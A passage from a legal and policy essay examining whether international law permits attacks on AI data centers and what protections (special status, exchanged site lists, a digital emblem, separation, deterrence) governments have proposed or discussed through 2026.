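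The law counts only a concrete and direct advantage, which is harder to show for an attack on an AI model in training than for one on a nuclear warhead. A commander knows roughly what an existing warhead can do, but the model might become extremely dangerous or turn out only slightly better than earlier ones. The test excludes speculative gains, such as a 1 percent chance that destroying the model would prevent a million deaths. If such gains counted, a commander could multiply the two numbers to get 10,000 deaths prevented on average, and might then consider 5,000 civilian deaths acceptable. Anyone with a sufficiently frightening forecast could justify almost any amount of harm in the same way.

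The military advantage from an attack doesn't have to be immediate, however. A laboratory developing missile guidance or cyberweapons for an enemy army can be a lawful target before the weapons are ready, and this could include a laboratory that uses AI to develop them. The laboratory's military work makes it a target, and a general resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons doesn't strengthen the legal case for attacking it. If a company is training a model for the public, the attacker still needs reliable evidence that the army will use the building, and a powerful model's military uses aren't sufficient evidence of that.

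Likening AI to nuclear weapons could still influence how people apply the rules. A commander who thinks of a data center as a warhead may accept weaker evidence of its military use and tolerate more civilian harm. That would misuse the test, but outsiders would find it hard to detect because so much depends on what the commander considered reasonable.

### Attacking before a war

The proposals to attack a rival's AI project mostly concern countries at peace with each other. Such an attack would also have to comply with the UN Charter, which forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorizes it or they are acting in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A missile strike would start an armed conflict, so the data center would still have to be a military objective under the laws of war.

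Governments disagree about whether a state may defend itself before it has been attacked. Those that accept this usually require the attack to be imminent. The classic formula comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Training a model doesn't come close to meeting this standard. The attacking state would have to show that its rival was about to use force, and that talks, inspections or better defenses could not have prevented it.

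Some governments read imminence more loosely. In 2002 the United States argued that the concept had to be adapted to enemies who could use weapons of mass destruction without warning. Under the most permissive reading, a state may act when it would otherwise lose its last chance to stop an attack. Likening AI to nuclear weapons could help a government most under this reading, because the government could argue that the last chance to stop a superintelligence comes before training ends, long before anyone has used it.

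Even then, the government would have to show that an attack was coming. A rival may want superintelligence to cure diseases, get rich or deter its enemies, and gaining a decisive advantage is not itself an armed attack. Many more governments would have to accept Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that racing for dominance is an act of aggression before that claim could serve as a legal defense.

The closest precedent, Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor, counts against attacks on data centers. Israel claimed self-defense against a future nuclear weapon, but the Security Council called the attack a clear violation of the UN Charter. If the Council rejected that argument for a reactor, it is hard to see why an attack on a data center should be easier to justify. Later Council votes are poor evidence of what states think is lawful, because the United States can veto any condemnation of its own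 strikes or Israel's.

The rival's lack of hostile intent weakens a claim of self-defense even more if the fear is that the rival will lose control of its AI, because self-defense is a response to an attack and the danger would come from an accident. Yudkowsky's scenario fits better with action authorized by the Security Council, which has broad powers to deal with threats to peace, though any permanent member could veto it.

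Sites in neutral countries raise the same issue during a war. UNIDIR warns that an army's cloud services may run on servers in a neutral state, which could tempt the army's enemy to attack there. The servers' military use would not by itself justify using force on the neutral state's territory.

Covert sabotage is legally less risky. If a hacker corrupts a training run without damaging any machines, many governments would not call it a use of force, although it could still violate the target country's sovereignty. That country would then have a weak legal case for responding with missiles.

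## 2015 to 2026: proposed rules to protect computing infrastructure

Under the ordinary laws of war, a data center can lose its protection as soon as an army rents part of it. Governments could agree on stronger protection, modeled on the special rules that already exist for dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. So far they have agreed only on a 2015 UN norm, which covers hacking but not bombing.

### The 2015 norm

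In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for state behavior in cyberspace. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public.

On December 23, 2015, the UN General Assembly asked all states to follow these norms. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms are voluntary, so nobody checks whether states comply or penalizes those that don't. They are also meant for peacetime. Russia could have argued that it was already at war with Ukraine and that the laws of war applied instead, but it would have had to admit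 to both the war and the hacking.

Each government decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. Britain designated data centers as critical in September 2024, so a foreign state that used hacking to wreck a British one would probably be breaking the norm. But the norm covers only intentional damage, so intruders who haven't yet broken anything haven't violated it. In 2024, for example, US agencies reported that Chinese hackers had been inside the networks of American power and water companies for years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a war.

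### Silos, enrichment plants and power stations

Justifying a stronger rule would require a reason to treat data centers differently from warehouses, and that reason depends on what people think an AI data center resembles.

If a data center resembles a missile silo, it is a weapon site, and an enemy may attack it at any time during a war. If it resembles a uranium enrichment plant, it might be about to produce a weapon. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel, with about 5 percent of the uranium in the form that splits easily, or bomb material, with about 90 percent, so outsiders want to inspect such plants, and some governments have attacked them in peacetime. If it resembles a power station, it mainly serves civilians, and attackers should spare it unless it makes a real contribution to the enemy's war effort.

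### Special protection

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dikes and nuclear power plants, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. A nuclear plant loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Armed forces can identify what the rule protects without inspectors, because dams are visible and anyone can work out who lives downstream.

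A data center contains nothing comparable. Its diesel and batteries can burn, but an attack would harm civilians mostly by cutting off the services it provides. Article 56 leaves out coal and gas power stations for the same reason. Comparing data centers to power stations therefore supports ordinary civilian protection, but it supports special protection only if the comparison is to nuclear power stations.

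The argument that a superintelligent AI is itself a dangerous force, like the water behind a dam, would work only if an attack damaged the controls on the AI and left the AI running. Bombing a server destroys whatever is running on it instead of releasing it.

Governments could instead write a new article about the loss of services. Article 54 of the same protocol is a closer model, since it protects things civilians need to survive, such as crops and drinking-water installations. A similar article could protect data centers whose loss would foreseeably kill people, such as those that run emergency services. Attackers would have to know what each data center did, and operators rarely reveal that. If the new article kept Article 56's exception for military support, many of the sites an enemy most wants to hit would also lose protection, because a data center used every day to select targets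 supports military operations regularly and directly.

An amendment would bind only the states that ratified it, and the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined even the original protocol. The existing protection also has a mixed record. The Kakhovka dam in Ukraine collapsed in June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it, flooding dozens of towns and villages. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

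Article 56 might incidentally give a few data centers some protection, because it also covers military objectives at or near a nuclear plant if attacking them could release radiation. Amazon, for example, has a data center campus next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An attacker bound by the protocol would have to consider the reactors before bombing the data centers.

### An exchanged list of sites

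On December 31, 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Pakistan had feared that its enrichment plant at Kahuta would be attacked, as Iraq's Osirak reactor had been. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material, whether or not they serve a weapons program. It prohibits any action, direct or indirect, aimed at damaging them.

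The two governments have exchanged the coordinates of their sites every January 1 since 1992, including after they fought in 1999 and after they attacked each other with missiles and drones in May 2025. This shows that enemies can protect even the plants that make material for bombs, if each has such plants and fears losing them.

The agreement doesn't provide for inspections. After the first exchange of lists, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. But each government has some incentive to list its sites, because the agreement doesn't protect a site that it hides.

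The same incentive would encourage governments to list too many data centers. The United States has thousands, and its government would be tempted to list all of them, including those full of military servers. A cap of 25 sites per country would force each side to choose. Disclosing the coordinates would reveal little if the listed sites were the largest ones, which anyone can find in satellite images.

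An agreement of this kind between the United States and China would conflict with MAIM, which depends on each side being able to sabotage the other's AI projects. A ban on "any action" would rule out corrupting a training run as well as launching a missile. Each government would then have to trust that the other's listed sites were not about to produce a decisive advantage. An agreement that protected only ordinary cloud sites, and not those that train the largest models, would be easier to negotiate, but many buildings are used for both.

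India and Pakistan also have a reason for restraint that the United States and China would lack, because fallout from a bombed reactor could drift back into the attacking country. Smoke from a burning data center in China would not harm the United States.

### The digital emblem

Hospitals and ambulances display the red cross or red crescent so that soldiers can recognize them. On July 9, 2026, the ICRC presented a prototype of a digital version, developed with ETH Zurich. The digital emblem would identify computer systems belonging to the Red Cross and Red Crescent or to military and civilian health services, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*.

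The emblem is a cryptographic signature. In broad terms, a hospital publishes a list of its network addresses and signs it with a secret key. An authority vouches that the key belongs to a hospital, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has forged or altered the list. An attacker's software could run this check automatically before causing damage. The check must not reveal the attacker, because no military hacker would expose an operation just to find out whether a server belongs to a hospital.

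The emblem would create no new legal protection. Medical services are already protected, and the ICRC's legal adviser Samit D'Cunha told Swissinfo that the goal is to make that protection visible online. The ICRC acknowledges that the mark can't guarantee safety, and it might help criminals find hospitals to extort. Several national Red Cross societies have tested the prototype. Taştan Sevinç (2026) reports in *Red Cross plans digital emblem to protect humanitarian services from cyberattacks* that the next steps are more testing and work on international technical standards.

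The emblem would do little to protect a data center as a whole. A cloud company is not a medical service, so it could not put the emblem on a building just because one of its customers is a hospital. The hospital could mark its own systems there, but the mark would have to move with them, and the company may move them to other machines or another city. A valid signature also proves only who issued it, so it would still look genuine if an army ran its targeting software behind a hospital's addresses.

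The emblem could help more with proportionality. Planners who found marked addresses in a building would have evidence that it held hospital systems, and could hardly claim later that they had no way of knowing. But they would have to check for the emblem before the attack, because a drone flying toward a set of coordinates doesn't check digital signatures.

### Separating military from civilian computing

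UNIDIR asks whether the defender's duty to take precautions requires governments to keep civilian data centers physically separate from military ones. A rule that clearly required this would bind armies and, through their contracts, the companies that serve them. The ICRC has campaigned on the same problem, and an animated video presented in its *Life or Death* (2026) explains how civilians become more vulnerable when they share a technology company's services with an army.

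Separation is the only one of these models that removes the reason for attacking a civilian building, but it can also make the military's software easier to destroy. Suppose a military spreads its software over twenty shared sites, any of which could keep it running alone, and an enemy has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying each site it attacks. The chance of destroying all twenty is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. If the military moves the software into two buildings of its own, the chance of losing both is 64 percent. It could build more dedicated sites to compensate, but that would cost money, and the enemy would know that every one was a lawful target.

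An army that separates its servers from civilian ones therefore makes itself easier to defeat, unless the enemy was already willing to bomb shared sites. An enemy that doesn't care about civilians would attack either way, so separation would put the army at much less of a disadvantage. Separation would also save the most lives in that case, at least if the enemy wanted to destroy military servers rather than civilian morale.

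Compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors could check that an army had its own data centers, but they could not tell from outside whether it also kept a spare copy of its software in a commercial cloud. Auditors could examine the cloud company's contracts and machines, but few defense ministries would let a rival's auditors do so. It would be more realistic for governments and companies to agree on practices in peacetime. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office have started work on voluntary guidelines for companies that supply AI to armed forces.

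### Threatening a response

Emily Harding of CSIS proposes that the United States treat attacks on critical American companies as attacks on itself. Her proposal would leave open which companies count, so the threat of a response would cover many of them without obliging the president to act in every case. She also wants the government to share intelligence with these companies faster and to consider acting as a backup insurer where ordinary policies exclude acts of war.

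This policy would need reliable evidence of who attacked, but no treaty or inspectors. Whether it would work depends on what the attacker has to lose. Suppose the attacker's gain from hitting a data center is 10 and the harm from American retaliation would be 50. The threat then deters an attacker that thinks retaliation is more than 20 percent likely. Because the list of protected companies is unpublished, the threat would be weaker for less prominent ones. An attacker that sees only a 10 percent chance that a small cloud company is on the list would go ahead.

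Deterrence is hardest during a war. The United States was already bombing Iran when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers, so further retaliation might have added only 15 to Iran's losses. To deter the strikes, the chance of retaliation would then have had to be at least 67 percent. Harding's proposal is therefore better suited to deterring attacks in peacetime than to protecting data centers during a war.

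Other governments could copy the policy. If China declared that an attack on Alibaba's servers was an attack on China, Americans who favor sabotaging Chinese AI would have to take the threat seriously. Such threats might make both sides more careful, but they would also make it more dangerous to mistake an accident at a data center for an attack, since each government would have staked its reputation on responding.

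### How the analogy changes each rule

| Rule | AI site as missile silo | AI site as enrichment plant | AI site as power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special protection | No basis for it in war | Not on Article 56's list, so it would need a new rule | Ordinary civilian protection, or a new rule about lost services |
| Exchanged list | Useful for limiting numbers, but a target list in war | A pledge not to attack, probably in return for inspections | A pledge not to attack that covers many sites and gives away few secrets |
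| Digital emblem | Unlawful misuse | No right to display it | Only for medical users' systems inside |
| Separation | The army's own sites, away from civilians | Civilian and military projects apart, with inspectors to check | Military customers out of civilian buildings |
| Declared response | Threats could extend to nuclear retaliation | The threat protects the project that rivals fear | A limited response to a limited attack |

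The choice of analogy matters most before a war. A silo is a lawful target once fighting starts, but that does not entitle a rival to strike first. Under the enrichment analogy, governments are tempted to strike in peacetime because they expect to lose their chance soon. The Osirak precedent shows that this fear does not legally justify an attack, and International Atomic Energy Agency resolutions have long condemned attacks on peaceful nuclear sites. The United States still bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The same analogy can also support a promise not to attack, as the 1988 agreement shows.

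An inspection system would be harder to build for AI than for uranium. An inspector can measure how enriched uranium is, and 5 percent is clearly different from 90 percent. No comparable measurement shows how close a model is to giving its owner a decisive advantage, and the chips that train a chatbot today could train a military system next month.

Most of the data centers that armed forces attacked in 2026 are comparable to power stations. They handled payments, email, taxi orders and television, and there is little public evidence of military use. A building where an army runs its own targeting software is comparable to a missile silo. The few sites that train the most advanced models are comparable to uranium enrichment plants, if one accepts that those models could lead to decisive weapons.

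A rule for "AI data centers" would therefore cover buildings with very different claims to protection. It would make more sense to base the rules on what each building does, and to reassess it when its use changes. The laws of war already require roughly this, so the analogies add less than their advocates might hope. They are most useful for deciding which further agreements to attempt, such as inspections for the largest training sites or separation for ordinary cloud sites.

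### Diplomacy in 2026

The UN set up the Global Mechanism to replace earlier temporary working groups as its forum for security issues in information technology. In July 2026 the ICRC told delegates there that its concerns included the military use of "civilian data centers". It asked them to agree on the risks this creates and find practical ways to protect civilian infrastructure from hostilities, according to ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs*. This is the clearest reference to data centers in the year's diplomacy, but the ICRC is a humanitarian organization and its request does not commit any state.

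The same statement cites a resolution that all states adopted at a Red Cross conference in October 2024. The resolution affirms that the laws of war protect civilians against risks from information technology, but it doesn't settle how those laws protect data. The ICRC wants states to pay particular attention to operations that cause no physical damage, because deleting a society's records can still harm it badly. In a separate working paper for the forum, the ICRC listed six threats to civilians, including the danger created when technology companies serve armies at war.

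A rule against bombing data centers doesn't fit neatly within the scope of either the forum or the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The forum deals with how states use information technology, while the attacks of 2026 hit that technology with drones and missiles. The autonomous weapons talks deal with how a weapon chooses its target, not with which buildings deserve protection.

The Global IHL Initiative was a more natural place for such rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) launched it in 2024 with Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa to get governments to respect existing international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war. Over 100 states and other participants took part in its work on information technology, and in July the ICRC announced that a document on the use of this technology in war would follow.

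In November 2026 the initiative presented its recommendations in Geneva, after discussions involving more than 160 countries. According to Arab News, the initiative urges states to make sure new technologies strengthen the protection of civilians. Much of the advice Arab News describes is about avoiding dehumanizing language, including in how soldiers refer to the enemy. The report does not mention data centers. The leaders of the 127 countries that had formally joined the initiative were invited to a conference in Jordan on December 7.

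"We don't need stricter rules," ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric told the Geneva meeting, calling instead for political commitment to the existing ones. In July the ICRC had asked states to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities required additional limits. The two positions are compatible if new limits cover specific technologies and leave the basic law unchanged. Still, her remark suggests that the initiative is unlikely to produce a rule like Article 56 for data centers. She has a point, because a government that ignores the present rules on civilian buildings would probably ignore a stricter one.

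The wider Red Cross movement also backed the initiative in a resolution that Europa Press' *Cruz Roja y Media Luna Roja piden más respeto* reported on December 3. The movement asked states to preserve indispensable infrastructure, such as hospitals and power plants. The examples Europa Press gives do not include data centers, although these would have been an obvious addition after the attacks that autumn, at least for people who accept the power-station analogy.

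On November 24 Latvia convened a UN Security Council debate on technology and conflict. According to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named three main risks: the military use of AI, disinformation, and an "uncontrolled race" between companies and countries. He spoke about AI's demand for energy and water, but did not name attacks on data centers as a main risk.

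Two speakers came closer. India's ambassador stressed the protection of critical information infrastructure and the continuity of essential civilian services. Frederick Humphries of Microsoft, which was on Iran's March target list, spoke about cyberattacks rather than drones. He said that attackers can now exploit a newly found software flaw in less than 24 hours. IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* reports his conclusion that governments have less time to verify what has happened or explain their intentions, which makes escalation harder to prevent.

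Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that the foundations of international security, including the laws of war, remained as relevant as ever (TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). But agreeing that the law applies doesn't settle disputes over what a building is used for, as with Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The UN Security Council has a new informal expert group on technology, which first met on November 18, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group could discuss data centers, but Russia and the United States can each veto any binding decision by the council.

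The talks between the United States and China matter most for the largest AI sites, since those two countries have the most to lose. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the new dialogue would meet by November. Before leaving for China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He did not include a promise not to attack AI sites among these aims.

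Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and "major" is open to wide interpretation. The agreement also would not prevent a human commander from ordering the bombing of a data center.

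The two presidents and Vladimir Putin did approve a written declaration that day. Its four points, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration mentions neither AI nor data centers. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

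CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, proposed a narrower approach before the summits. It suggested that American and Chinese experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and then extend the talks to conventional weapons. Stokes and Remler wanted each side to be able to tell an accident from an intended attack, for example if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target. They expected critics to object that China had a poor record of keeping such agreements, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, and answered that this called for vigilance but was no reason to avoid talking. Their proposal doesn't mention data centers either, although Stokes's report on stopping a Chinese AI project came out less than four months later.

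Of the proposals under discussion, the incident channel would probably help AI sites the most in peacetime. If a large training site suddenly lost power, its government could ask the other side about the outage before deciding that the site was under attack. The answer would have some credibility if the two governments had already used the channel honestly for smaller incidents. It would have much less if either was known to be preparing covert sabotage meant to look like an ordinary fault, because a guilty government would also say that it knew nothing.
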